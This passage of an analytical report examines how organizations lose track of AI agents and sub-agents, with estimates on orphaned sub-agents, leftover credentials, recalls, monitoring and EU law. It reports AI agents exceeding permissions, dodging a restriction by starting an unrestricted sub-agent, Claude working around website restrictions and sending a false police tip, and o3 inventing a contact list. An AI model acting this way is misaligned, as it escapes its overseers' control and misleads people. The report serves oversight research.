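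Surveys suggest that such surprises are common, although the questions are loosely worded. In the Zenity survey, 53% of organizations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions, and only 8% of respondents said this never happened. In many of these cases, staff had probably granted the agent more access than they meant to, so the system allowed the action. Salt Security's *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026) reports that 49.8% of respondents had confirmed or suspected an agent action that their organization did not intend, expect or authorize. Salt, which sells tools for detecting such actions, drops the word "suspected" when it says that half of organizations "have had" one.

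The most serious difference is that an agent can obtain access that nobody gave it. If the invoice agent has permission to create API keys, it might create one to complete a task and leave it behind. In the Aembit survey, 79% of respondents believed that agents create new access routes that are difficult to monitor, though this figure measures opinion rather than the number of such routes. A script can also create keys if a developer has programmed it to. Denying either an agent or a script permission to create credentials would block this route.

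That refusal doesn't stop an agent from using a key it finds. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 machines infected by Shai-Hulud 2, a malicious program that steals credentials. The machines held 33,185 different secrets, almost five per machine. More than half of the machines were automated build servers, not personal computers. An agent that can read files on such a machine could come across keys to systems that nobody meant it to use. Its inventory entry would list only the access that staff had granted, not the keys it had found or the access it had passed to other agents.

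## Do agents that start other agents make the problem grow faster?

An agent passes on access whenever it starts a sub-agent, because the new instance needs tools and credentials. One request can start hundreds of instances, and no person has to register any of them. A security team may never need to know about individual instances that finish within minutes and leave nothing behind, but each request that leaves behind keys or scheduled jobs makes the team's inventory less complete.

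### How an agent starts another

A person, a fixed script or the model itself can start a sub-agent. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, which use a language model to edit and test software. Five of them could start sub-agents. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, the model has full control, with separate commands to start a sub-agent, send it further instructions, wait for its result and close it. In OpenCode, the model chooses from a set of specialists, and the program around the model determines what each specialist may do. Prometheus's developers built delegation into a graph of steps instead of giving the model a command for it.

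Rombaut studied fixed versions of the code, so later releases may work differently. The study leaves out Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because Anthropic distributes it without readable source code, but Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes in detail how it uses sub-agents. Claude normally decides when to delegate, based on a short description of each available sub-agent. A user can also require a particular sub-agent by tagging its name. According to Anthropic, Claude can start a general-purpose sub-agent even if the developer has defined none.

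Claude Code can delegate to as many as a thousand copies of itself in one run, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), which Soldani checked against Anthropic's documentation in November 2026. The handbook recommends a scripted workflow for jobs that need dozens or hundreds of agents.

### What a sub-agent inherits

An ordinary Claude Code sub-agent starts with its own instructions, Claude's summary of the task, and usually the project's instruction files, but not the conversation that led to the task. A "fork" is a sub-agent that receives the whole conversation. By default, Claude can start forks on its own.

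Sub-agents inherit the main agent's tools more freely than its context. A sub-agent gets most of those tools unless the developer restricts them. It can also share the main agent's existing connections to outside services, and Soldani notes that it runs under the same credentials. If the user has let the main agent skip permission prompts, its sub-agents skip them too, even if their own definitions specify stricter settings.

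A sub-agent can also have access that its parent lacks. Anthropic lets developers connect a sub-agent to an outside tool and keep that tool out of the main conversation. If the retailer did this with its payroll system, its inventory could correctly list the invoice agent as having no payroll connection, even though that agent could start a sub-agent that has one.

### When a sub-agent ends

A sub-agent normally ends when it returns a result to the agent that started it. Some products also limit how long it can run. Rombaut found that each sub-agent in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has a maximum number of turns and a deadline, after which it gets one last turn to report. Claude Code has an optional turn limit.

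A Claude Code sub-agent that starts others usually waits for them to finish. The exception is when a script runs Claude Code without its interactive screen and forks are turned off. Sub-agents then start others in the background and don't wait, so a child can keep running after its parent finishes. The main conversation still receives the child's report. A background sub-agent can also leave a command running on the computer after its own turn ends.

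Claude can resume most types of sub-agent after they finish, with their full history and the same identifier. Anyone counting instances therefore has to decide whether three runs under one identifier count as one instance or three.

### One request, many instances

Suppose that each agent starts five others, to a depth of three layers below the first agent. These numbers are invented. The total is:

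1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 instances

If each agent starts b others and this continues for d layers, the total, including the first agent, is (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1). With five children per agent and three layers, the last layer holds 125 of the 156 agents, or 80%. Adding a fourth layer would raise the total to 781. Keeping three layers but doubling the children per agent to ten would raise it to 1,111.

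Claude Code's default settings wouldn't allow the tree of 156 to run all at once. They permit three layers of sub-agents but only 20 running sub-agents per session. Once five in the first layer and 15 in the second are running, attempts to start another fail until one finishes. Users can raise both limits, and Claude Code doesn't enforce the limit of 20 in its "ultracode" mode.

Anthropic sets no limit on the total number of sub-agents in a session. A session that always has 20 running, each for six minutes, starts 200 an hour and 4,800 a day. Each one costs money because its requests count towards the same usage limits as the main conversation. This expense may restrain growth before any technical limit does.

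Large runs are already happening. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a project in which about 950 Claude agents searched DNA data for 21 hours, with only high-level direction from Anthropic's scientists. They found an enzyme system whose function is still unknown. The number of agents running at once depends on how long each one ran. It would be 950 if they all ran for the full 21 hours, but would average fewer than five if each ran for six minutes.

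### Delegation without end

An agent might also hand its entire task to a sub-agent, which hands the same task to another, and so on, without any of them doing the work. Ehrlich and Blackman (2026), in *LCM*, watched for this while testing Volt, a coding agent their company makes, and saw no excessive or runaway delegation.

Volt had a guard against runaway delegation. Before a sub-agent could start another, it had to state which part of the work it would hand over and which part it would keep. If it would keep nothing, Volt blocked the request and instructed it to do the work itself. Ehrlich and Blackman report no comparison with the guard switched off, so it is unclear whether the guard prevented runaway delegation or the model would have avoided it anyway. The developers also evaluated their own product, using a single benchmark that tests reasoning over long texts.

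Ehrlich and Blackman argue that the guard makes a depth limit unnecessary because each level must have less work than the one above. But the chain could still be long. If each sub-agent kept 1% of the work it received and passed on the rest, about half of the original task would still be passed on after 69 levels.

The guard also doesn't apply when an agent splits its work among several sub-agents in parallel. The tree of 156 could therefore grow without triggering it if each agent divided its task into five separate parts. Volt has a tool for this kind of splitting, which sub-agents can also use. Ehrlich and Blackman report no endless recursion from it in their own use, probably because each level works on a smaller piece. But a tree that finishes can still contain a great many instances.

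### Why the number of starts misleads

The number of sub-agents running at one time depends on how long they last as well as how many start:

number running = starts per day × average lifetime in days

Suppose a company's agents start 10,000 sub-agents a day and each runs for six minutes. That adds up to 60,000 minutes of running time per day. Since a day has 1,440 minutes, about 42 sub-agents are running at any time on average. If the company keeps starting them at the same rate, that average stays the same, even though the total number started reaches 3.65 million after a year.

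Anything that outlasts its sub-agent accumulates unless someone removes it. If the company starts the same hypothetical 10,000 sub-agents a day and 1% of them each leave one thing behind, it gains 100 leftover items a day and has 36,500 after a year with no clean-up. The table shows how these totals change with the share of sub-agents that leave something behind.

| Share leaving something behind | New items per day | Items after a year | Normal sub-agents running at once |
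|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 365 | 42 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3,650 | 42 |
| 1% | 100 | 36,500 | 42 |
| 5% | 500 | 182,500 | 42 |

A second company could start a million sub-agents a day, a hundred times as many as the first, and have the same 36,500 items after a year if only 0.01% of them left something behind. The share of sub-agents that leave something behind matters as much as the number started, and it is much harder to see.

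The total also depends on clean-up. If the 100 daily items were credentials that expired after 30 days, the company would never have more than about 3,000 working ones. If they lasted until someone revoked them, and the company revoked 9% a year, as in GitGuardian's data on older leaks, the number would eventually level off at about 406,000.

### What a sub-agent can leave behind

At least five kinds of thing can outlast a sub-agent's task. The examples below are invented and use the retailer's invoice agent.

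| Left behind | Example | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A running sub-agent | It waits for a supplier's reply after the main agent has finished | A time limit, or someone stopping it |
| A scheduled job | It sets up a weekly check on one late invoice | Someone deleting the schedule |
| A credential | It creates an API key to download bank statements | Expiry or revocation |
| A cloud resource | It creates a temporary database to compare invoices | Someone deleting the database |
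| Stored memory | It notes that one supplier always invoices twice | Someone correcting or deleting the note |

Scheduled jobs deserve the most attention because they can start more agents. In Claude Code, ordinary background sub-agents can't use the scheduling tools, but members of an "agent team" (a group of cooperating sessions) can. Soldani warns that a scheduled cloud routine runs with every credential connected to the user's account. A forgotten routine could therefore have much wider access than the task that prompted it.

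Agents usually need no special feature to create new keys and databases. Background sub-agents in Claude Code can run ordinary shell commands if the permission settings allow it. With those commands, a sub-agent can create whatever the user's own cloud account is allowed to create. The cloud provider will normally list the new key or database, but the list may not show that an agent made it or why.

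Stored memory grants no access, so a security team may have little reason to list it in an identity inventory. But it can affect agents that start much later. In Claude Code, a developer can give a sub-agent a memory folder that lasts across conversations, and part of the folder's main file loads each time that sub-agent starts. Rombaut found that the models in Cline and Gemini CLI can also write instructions for their own later sessions.

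*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a false record misled several agents in the AI Village, an experiment in which each agent has its own computer, email account and persistent memory. In mid-2025, four agents were organizing an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. Claude Sonnet couldn't find the list and created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and all four searched for it over four days, although people repeatedly told them that it didn't exist. None of these agents had started another, but a sub-agent could leave a misleading file in the same way.

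### When the parent stops first

The running sub-agent in the table can become an orphan if someone stops its parent. In a report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, a research organization, describe a scenario in which a supervisor agent starts sub-agents and gives them tasks. Someone then terminates the supervisor, but the sub-agents keep running "invisibly and ungoverned".

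Suppose the retailer's finance manager notices that the invoice agent is sending mistaken reminders, and an administrator ends the main run. The agent's four sub-agents are separate processes, and the command doesn't reach them. They still have a valid mail credential, so they keep searching emails and perhaps sending reminders. The agent that was supposed to collect their results no longer exists, and the administrator's screen shows that the job has stopped.

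Most such orphans would probably not last long. A sub-agent searching 200 emails will finish and have nothing left to do. Sub-agents become a lasting problem when their task has no natural end, such as watching a mailbox for replies. Reid and colleagues treat the failure as a gap in how an organization manages identities and agent lifecycles. Their remedies include passing the stop signal down to every sub-agent, setting time limits, and capping the number of sub-agents.

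Revoking the shared mail credential would cut off mail access for all four orphans, although they might continue to run. If each had its own token, the administrator would have to know about all four to revoke their access. Reid and colleagues add that a change of permissions during a long task should interrupt agents already working. A system that checks permissions only at the start would let them continue.

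It is unclear how often sub-agents become orphans. Reid and colleagues explain how the failure happens but give no rate. They also write that real-world data on agent failures remain scarce, partly because incident databases include only public cases and companies worry about their reputations. The cases that become known are dramatic, such as a coding agent deleting a live database. A sub-agent that ran for ten minutes after its parent stopped would rarely make the news, so public reports probably miss most such cases.

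The attackers who broke into Microsoft in 2023 created new applications, which would have remained if Microsoft had shut down only the old test application. Similarly, if an AI agent has permission to create applications, those applications and their access could remain after the agent is shut down.

### Sub-agents as containers

There is a good case against giving each sub-agent its own inventory entry. Organizations already run huge numbers of short-lived containers and don't normally name an owner for each one. They can record the template the containers start from, the system that runs them and the account they use. On this view, a sub-agent is another short-lived process under an existing identity, and all 156 instances in the invented tree need only one entry.

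The invoice agent's entry could hold most of the information the inventory needs about its sub-agents. If they use the invoice agent's credentials, that entry already records who is responsible for them, what they can reach and how to revoke their access. A separate entry for each sub-agent would go out of date as quickly as a list of short-lived tokens.

The comparison is weaker for what the processes do. Two containers from the same template normally start the same program, but two sub-agents from the same configuration may have very different tasks, because the parent writes the instructions each time. One might search for late invoices while the other negotiates with a supplier. The configuration records what both were able to do, but only a log of the parent's messages records what each was asked to do.

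One entry is also too few when a sub-agent has access that its parent lacks, or leaves something behind. A company that tracks its containers only by template still needs a separate entry for a database that a container leaves behind. The same rule would work for agents, with the company logging short-lived instances and adding anything that outlasts them to the inventory. This would keep the inventory small, but the company would have to notice when something outlasts its creator.

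### Which instance acted, and for whom

When sub-agents share their parent's identity, an investigator may be unable to tell which one acted or who authorized it. Suppose one of the retailer's four sub-agents emails a supplier and offers a 20% discount on a disputed bill. The mail system's log records the shared account and the time, but not which sub-agent sent the message or whether the finance manager wanted anyone to offer discounts.

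Reid and colleagues treat these as two separate problems. Causal attribution, which means finding the agent that produced an outcome, can fail because part of the record is missing or because nobody can pick out the decisive step in a complete record. Sometimes there is no decisive step, because many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. Better logs help with the first two difficulties but not the third, because there is no single culprit to find.

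Principal attribution, which means tracing an agent's action back to an accountable person, can fail even when the investigator knows which agent acted. The agent may use a service account that several people share, or it may serve several people without recording who requested each task. The Aembit survey found that many organizations already run agents on shared accounts. Reid and colleagues think existing standards can solve the problem within one organization, and they recommend giving each agent instance its own identifier, including otherwise identical sub-agents.

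Some products already keep much of the necessary record. Claude Code stores a separate transcript for each sub-agent under its own identifier. OpenHands, another coding agent that Rombaut studied, records delegation in the same history as every other action. Soldani explains that companies can also export Claude Code's activity data, in which every event carries the identifier of the prompt that led to it. An investigator could use these identifiers to trace everything that followed from one user's instruction.

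These records have to be kept until someone needs them. By default, Claude Code deletes sub-agent transcripts after 30 days. Microsoft took about seven weeks to detect the 2023 intrusion, so after a similar delay, an investigator would find the earliest transcripts already deleted. The investigator would also have to match the agent's records with those of the mail system. If four sub-agents used the same account in the same minute, the time alone might not show which one sent the message.

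Even a perfect record of who did what may not show whether anyone authorized it. The finance manager might have asked the main agent to "sort out the late invoices", and the main agent might have told a sub-agent to settle the dispute. Each step was a plausible reading of the instruction before it, but nobody clearly approved a discount. Claude Code partly guards against this by never treating a message from one agent as the user's approval when another agent needs permission. This helps only if the product asks for permission before sending the email.

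An agent can also get around a restriction by starting a sub-agent that isn't subject to it, as Reid and colleagues describe. In the earlier retailer example, the invoice agent could obtain salary data through the payroll sub-agent. Limits on what an agent may delegate are meant to prevent this, but the company has to apply them to the sub-agent as well as to its parent.

### How much faster the losses grow

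Starting more agents doesn't necessarily leave more forgotten resources behind. If a task needs one temporary database whether one agent or 156 do the work, the number of forgotten databases would grow with the number of tasks, not the number of agents. But if every agent creates its own API key and fails to delete it 1% of the time, a request that uses 156 agents leaves an average of 1.56 keys, compared with 0.01 for a request that uses one. Real tasks probably fall somewhere between these cases.

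The number of forgotten jobs would grow faster over time only if those jobs started agents that left more jobs behind. Suppose a company has 100 forgotten jobs that each start an agent every night, and each run has a 1% chance of creating another such job. After a year there would be about 3,800 jobs (100 × 1.01^365). If staff instead forgot one new job a day, there would be 465. A limit on how many layers of agents can start other agents wouldn't prevent this faster growth if each nightly run began a new session and the layer count restarted at zero. Withholding scheduling tools from sub-agents, as Claude Code mostly does, is a more direct protection.

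Sub-agents multiply the number of instances and make actions harder to trace. The evidence doesn't show that they make organizations lose track of credentials, jobs or running agents faster. Rombaut studied source code, and Ehrlich and Blackman looked for endless delegation, so neither study measured what sub-agents left behind. No one appears to have measured the share that persists, on which the calculation depends.

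A company could use its existing tools to measure whether sub-agents make the problem grow faster. Claude Code can run a script whenever a sub-agent starts or stops, which would give a complete count of starts and stops in sessions where the script is active. The company could list its keys, schedules and cloud resources, run a few hundred ordinary tasks, and check a week later for new items that nobody needs. It could then repeat the test on similar tasks with delegation turned off. If both sets of tasks left the same number of unneeded items, the company would have little reason to count sub-agents in its inventory, though it would still need to log what they did.

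## Which oversight plans depend on knowing every agent?

An incomplete list of agents can be enough to estimate how they usually behave, but not to make sure that every agent with a certain flaw has stopped.

Suppose a company's list leaves out 5% of its agents, and auditors who test agents from the list find that 4% of them mishandle customer data. If the missing agents are much like the others, the true figure is still about 4%. However different they are, it is between 3.8% (if none of them mishandles data) and 8.8% (if all of them do), apart from sampling error. Most plans for overseeing agents tolerate gaps in the list less well than this audit does, but better than a recall that must reach every agent.

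### Identifiers and registries

Several of the main proposals come from researchers led by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three ways to learn where agents are in use and who uses them: identifiers that agents present to others, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. Chan and colleagues' paper on IDs for AI systems describes how an identifier for each running instance could help someone shut it down.

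In their scenario, a user's agent deals with many websites to recommend media and products. It malfunctions, spams discussion forums and overloads other services with requests. Each website can block the agent, but it can still move on to new ones. If the agent has shown every website the same identifier, they can all report that identifier to the company running the agent. After several such complaints, the company investigates and can stop the agent everywhere.

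This scenario doesn't require a complete list of agents in advance, because the agent presents its identifier to each website it visits. But the agent must have an identifier, and the websites must record it. If 80% of agents carried identifiers and 80% of websites recorded them, only about 64% of visits would leave a usable record (0.8 × 0.8), assuming the two were unrelated. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also notes that identifiers are useful only if other parties can recognize them.

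An agent without an identifier would keep most of its access under this plan. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could limit how many requests such agents make, and that any requirement for identifiers should focus on high-impact actions such as large payments or contacting people. Request limits would help against spam, but a fraudulent payment may need only one request.

Agents that people run for themselves are a larger gap. Chan and colleagues leave the details to future work and suggest copying Let's Encrypt, which automated the creation of website certificates. In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an assessment by an international group of researchers, judged that identity schemes for agents were at an early stage and that it was too soon to tell whether they would work at scale.

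A central registry would be stricter. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose registering each agent as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or company. They argue that organizations should admit only registered agents. An unregistered agent would then lose access only where somebody checked the registry. For the registry to be nearly complete, gatekeepers would need as much reach over agents as browsers have over website certificates.

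### A person who answers for each agent

Chan and colleagues also suggest that each agent should have at least one person who can answer for its actions. They compare this to licence plates, which link cars to drivers. The person's name need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when someone needs it for legal action. Inside a single company, the sponsor that Microsoft wants for each agent has much the same role.

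A plan to give every agent an owner has nowhere to record one for an agent missing from the list, even if the person who built it knows it exists. Each missing agent weakens the plan only a little, because the other agents keep their owners. But coverage would be low from the start, because few organizations in the Zenity-sponsored survey had a defined owner for nearly all of their agents.

A complete list of owners also goes out of date. Suppose a company names an owner for every agent but never updates the list, and 15% of the owners leave or change jobs each year. After three years, about 61% of the entries would still be correct (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85).

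The right person may also have too many agents to look after. If every employee really had the 79 agents reported in Palo Alto Networks' survey, checking each one for five minutes a week would take each employee more than six and a half hours.

### Monitoring what agents do

Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's actions as they happen, usually with software, and flagging or stopping those that break a rule. Chan and colleagues think it works best for clear rules, such as limits on which tools an agent may use. They expect the companies that run models for users to see a substantial share of agent activity, because the most capable models were available only through those companies. Staufer and colleagues' later index of agent products supports this.

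These companies can therefore monitor an agent that their customer has forgotten. The retailer's invoice agent could be missing from the retailer's inventory and still send every request through the model company's checks. But those checks would probably not catch a mistaken reminder, because the model company doesn't know which invoices the retailer has paid.

These checks don't cover agents whose owners run the model themselves. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could watch for very large deployments, which use a noticeable amount of computing power, but a single forgotten agent would use too little to stand out.

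Monitoring also loses value gradually as coverage falls when the aim is to catch individual agents breaking rules. If it covers 95% of agents, and the rest break rules at the same rate, it can catch at most 95% of these cases. Other problems are visible only when someone compares several agents. For example, two agents might coordinate to keep prices high while each looks normal alone. At 95% coverage, the chance that monitoring covers both is about 90%, and the chance that it covers every agent in a group of five is about 77%.

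Mass behaviour is easier to spot. If thousands of agents move money at the same time and threaten to overload a bank, a monitor that covers half of them would still detect it.

Chan and colleagues also propose agent channels, which are separate entrances for agents to a website or other service. If a harmful message were spreading from agent to agent, the service could close the agent entrance and leave the human one open. They warn that this might not affect all agent activity. An agent that used the human entrance would stay connected, and if it carried the harmful message, it could restart the spread once the agent entrance reopened.

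### Recalling a flawed agent

A recall is an attempt to reach every copy of a faulty product. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, can require one for high-risk systems, meaning those that could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Under *Article 20*, a supplier with reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The supplier must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the organizations that use the system.

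Unless the supplier can disable the system centrally, a recall requires the supplier to know its customers and each customer to know where it runs the system. If the supplier can reach 95% of its customers and each of them can find 95% of its copies, the recall will reach about 90% of all copies.

Even a good list gives poor odds of finding every copy. Suppose a company's list includes 95% of its agents, and 20 agents turn out to share a dangerous flaw. If each of the 20 has a 95% chance of being on the list, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are on it is:

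0.95^20 ≈ 0.36, or 36%

The company would miss one flawed agent on average, but it would miss at least one nearly two-thirds of the time. The table gives the chance of a complete recall for other lists and other numbers of flawed agents.

| Share of agents on the list | 5 flawed agents | 20 flawed agents | 100 flawed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | Less than 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
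| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A recall that misses one agent can still prevent most of the harm. If 20 agents would each do the same amount of damage, stopping 19 prevents 95% of it. The recall fails outright only if the remaining agent is enough to cause the harm, perhaps because it can empty a bank account or restart the other 19.

The calculation also assumes that each agent is equally likely to be missing, independently of the others. In practice, agents of the same kind often go missing together, which can improve the odds of a complete recall. If all 20 agents came from one template and the company lists its agents by template, it will find either all of them or none. The chance of finding all 20 is then 95% instead of 36%, and the chance of missing all 20 is 5%.

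Gaps in a list of agents are worse than random gaps would be when whatever keeps an agent off the list also makes it more dangerous. An employee who builds an agent without approval may skip both registration and security review. A neglected agent may disappear from the records and miss software updates, like the neglected model servers that Xu and colleagues studied.

For example, a company might have 1,000 agents and list 950 of them. It built 900 on its official platform and listed 890 of those. Employees made the other 100 with their own tools, and only 60 of these are listed. If 20 agents share a flaw that comes from one of the employees' tools, the company will miss eight of them on average, compared with one if the flawed agents were spread randomly across all 1,000. It also has practically no chance of finding all 20. The company can't detect this problem from its overall coverage,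 which is still 95%.

Even a successful recall may come too late to repair the damage. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works, or about 6%, included any way to undo what an agent had done. Some of the 27 could only restore the agent's own memory. Ways to reverse an effect outside the system, such as a payment, were rarer. Undoing an action also requires a record of what the agent changed, which is less likely to exist for an agent that nobody listed.

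Who can order a recall depends on where the agents run. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. In the first, one organization controls every agent in the system and can stop all of them. In the second, several organizations run agents on a shared platform, and each has to rely on agreed rules and on the others. In the third, agents run on the open internet, where no central authority governs them, so a company could find all its own faulty agents and still be unable to stop anyone else's.

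### Tracing harm to someone responsible

Investigators often need much less than a complete list of agents. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent starts several sub-agents to make scam phone calls. The phone company receives each sub-agent's identifier and stores it with the call record. When victims complain, the police use the identifiers to find the companies that run the sub-agents. The police and these companies then follow the links back to the original agent and its user.

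To find the person who started a group of sub-agents, the police need only one complete trail. If there were 20 sub-agents and each had an independent 10% chance of leaving a usable trail, the chance that at least one did would be 88% (1 − 0.9^20). A list with 10% coverage could therefore be enough for the police, though it would be useless for recalling all 20 agents.

A scammer will try to avoid identifiers, though. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the user could choose companies that don't issue them or run the agents without such a company. None of the 20 agents might then leave a trail. They suggest that phone companies could refuse service to agents without identifiers. The police could also ask internet providers who had used a particular address, which takes longer but may work. Identifiers might therefore speed up such an investigation without determining whether it succeeds.

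An accident may involve only one agent, so if its trail is missing, investigators can't count on finding another. Even if they find the account behind an agent, they may not know who is liable. Blycha and colleagues argue that existing technical standards can show that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents.

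### What governments require

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that the Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models also apply to agents, and that the Commission's thinking about agents is "only preliminary". Since August 2, 2026, suppliers have had to design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This rule doesn't cover an agent that communicates only with other machines, according to *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* by AAIF, an industry foundation.

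The EU AI Act's registration duty applies to systems, not to each running copy. Article 49 (2024 version, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 49 Registration*) requires suppliers to register themselves and most kinds of high-risk system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. Suppliers must also register systems they have judged exempt from the high-risk category. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, reports that a 2026 amendment kept this requirement but reduced the information suppliers must give.

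The EU database will therefore not be a list of running agents. A product with a thousand customers could have one entry, however many copies each customer runs. Sub-agents are unlikely to add many entries, because the Commission's draft guidelines call for assessing complex and agentic systems as a whole, according to *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, a summary by another law firm, Arthur Cox. If a regulator learned of a dangerous flaw, it could use the database to identify the supplier, who would then have to find the customers.

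The main duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management, and says the others for high-risk systems were still in development.

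Once the duties start, an organization could take them on without noticing. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, a system can count as high-risk if its supplier presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. Under the same guidelines, an organization may also take on a supplier's duties if it changes an existing system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk.

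Suppose an employee at the retailer has a general office agent rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. The retailer may then have a supplier's duties for an agent that only this employee knows about. Those duties still apply if the agent is missing from the inventory, but it's unlikely that anyone will carry them out. Blycha and colleagues argue that harm from unapproved agents falls within what company directors ought to know, whether or not they know the agents exist.

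*AI Agents Under EU Law* describes suppliers' basic task as an "exhaustive inventory" of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A supplier could complete this inventory for a product without knowing how many copies its customers run.

NIST's work on agent identity has not produced requirements. Otsuka and colleagues reported in April 2026 that NIST's draft paper identified five focus areas but gave no guidance on implementation. A US initiative on standards for agents had begun in February, and there was no federal law on AI identity. Singapore published a model governance framework for agents in January 2026. Reid and colleagues' report for the Australian government offers practical guidance to organizations but makes no policy recommendations.

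### How a missing agent could contribute to a catastrophe

The lost accounts and agents described so far caused security breaches, expense and nuisance, but none came close to causing a catastrophe. A missing agent could contribute to one only if other things also went wrong.

A shutdown could miss some agents. Chan and colleagues point out that agents built on the same model can share weaknesses, so a single flaw could affect many organizations at once. They also worry that societies may come to depend on agents for essential services, which would make stopping them disruptive. If 20 agents with the same flaw help run a power network and the operator finds and stops 19, the last one could still cause a blackout, provided it has enough control over the network and no other safeguard blocks it.

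An agent could also cause harm for a long time because nobody is watching it. An attacker might have hijacked it, or it might be misaligned, pursuing aims its developers and users did not intend. An owner who checked the agent might notice, but an agent missing from the records may have no such owner. If a faulty agent had a 1% chance of causing serious harm each day, the risk would be 1% if someone stopped it after a day and 45% if it ran for 60 days (1 − 0.99^60). A list of agents would help much less against fast damage. Chan and colleagues warn that agents may take several consequential actions in quick succession before a person notices.

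An agent might also make copies of itself that nobody counts. Blycha and colleagues think unregistered agents capable of self-replication, together with slow legal reform, are likely to produce broad economic instability. They cite an Anthropic study from October 2026, *AI Models May Be Capable of Self-Replicating without Access to a Datacenter*. The study examines what models may be able to do and does not report that agents have spread in this way.

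If such copying happened, a registry that relies on owners to add their agents would contain none of the copies. The recall calculation would also be too optimistic, because it assumes a fixed number of agents. If one agent survived a recall and the number of agents doubled every day, there would be 32 after five days.

### Are the dangerous agents already under watch?

Most forgotten agents are probably too weak to matter for risks of this size. The agents with the most dangerous abilities need the strongest models, which a few companies run on their own computers and have good reason to watch closely. If so, oversight should concentrate on those companies, and gaps in an ordinary retailer's inventory of agents are a problem for its accountants and security staff.

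Much of this is right. A thousand forgotten agents that send mistaken payment reminders are a nuisance but not a catastrophe. Surveys that count unknown agents without recording what those agents can do therefore provide little evidence about catastrophic risk.

But an agent's danger depends on its access as well as its ability. One of the four credentials that Cloudflare overlooked had administrator rights. A simple agent that controls payments or electrical switches could do more harm than a highly capable one with no access to anything important. Even if only one in 100,000 forgotten agents had such access, a million forgotten agents would include about ten of them.

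The objection also relies on complete monitoring at the few companies that run the strongest models. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI stated that it had extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results) for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. Full coverage therefore seems achievable at a leading AI company, but outsiders shouldn't assume it has always been in place.

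The objection is more convincing as advice about which gaps to close first. A list that covers 95% of a company's agents, including every one that can move money, is safer than a list that covers 99% but misses an agent that can move money. Similarly, missing a few agents that run on the strongest models could matter more than missing thousands of office assistants.

### What a complete list would still miss

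An agent's entry on the list can be misleading. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, the document that describes the model's tests and risks. An identifier that linked to that card would have given people outdated information about the model.

Safety labels can mislead too. Chan and colleagues describe how TrustARC certified websites' privacy practices but often carried out no checks. They cite evidence that certified websites were significantly less trustworthy than others, perhaps because websites with something to hide had more to gain from a certificate. A registry of agents could have the same problem if registration were easy and people took it as a sign of safety.

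Even accurate entries don't show what an agent is doing. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic knew these agents existed, because it was running them in its own tests and internal use.

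One of these actions went unnoticed for about two months. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

An identifier attached to the tip might have allowed the police to contact Anthropic in July, but only if someone had read the message and realized it was false. A named owner would have helped only if that person had checked what the agent sent. Adding more agents to Anthropic's records would have made no difference, because the missing information was about what an agent had done.

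Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It could do this immediately because it controlled the systems the evaluations ran on. A company that discovered the same problem in agents scattered across its departments and suppliers would first have to find those agents.

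## What oversight works without a complete list?

A company that can't find all its agents can still control the credentials they depend on, the services that accept those credentials, and the money that pays for the agents. Some security specialists would start with these controls and give up on listing every identity.

### The case against listing everything first

Banerjee, whose employer sells identity software, considers a full inventory obsolete because so many credentials are short-lived. Banerjee adds that many teams realize this only after investing heavily in one. If a company issued 10,000 credentials a day and each lasted ten minutes, a list of the day's credentials would have 10,000 entries at midnight, but only about 70 would still work.

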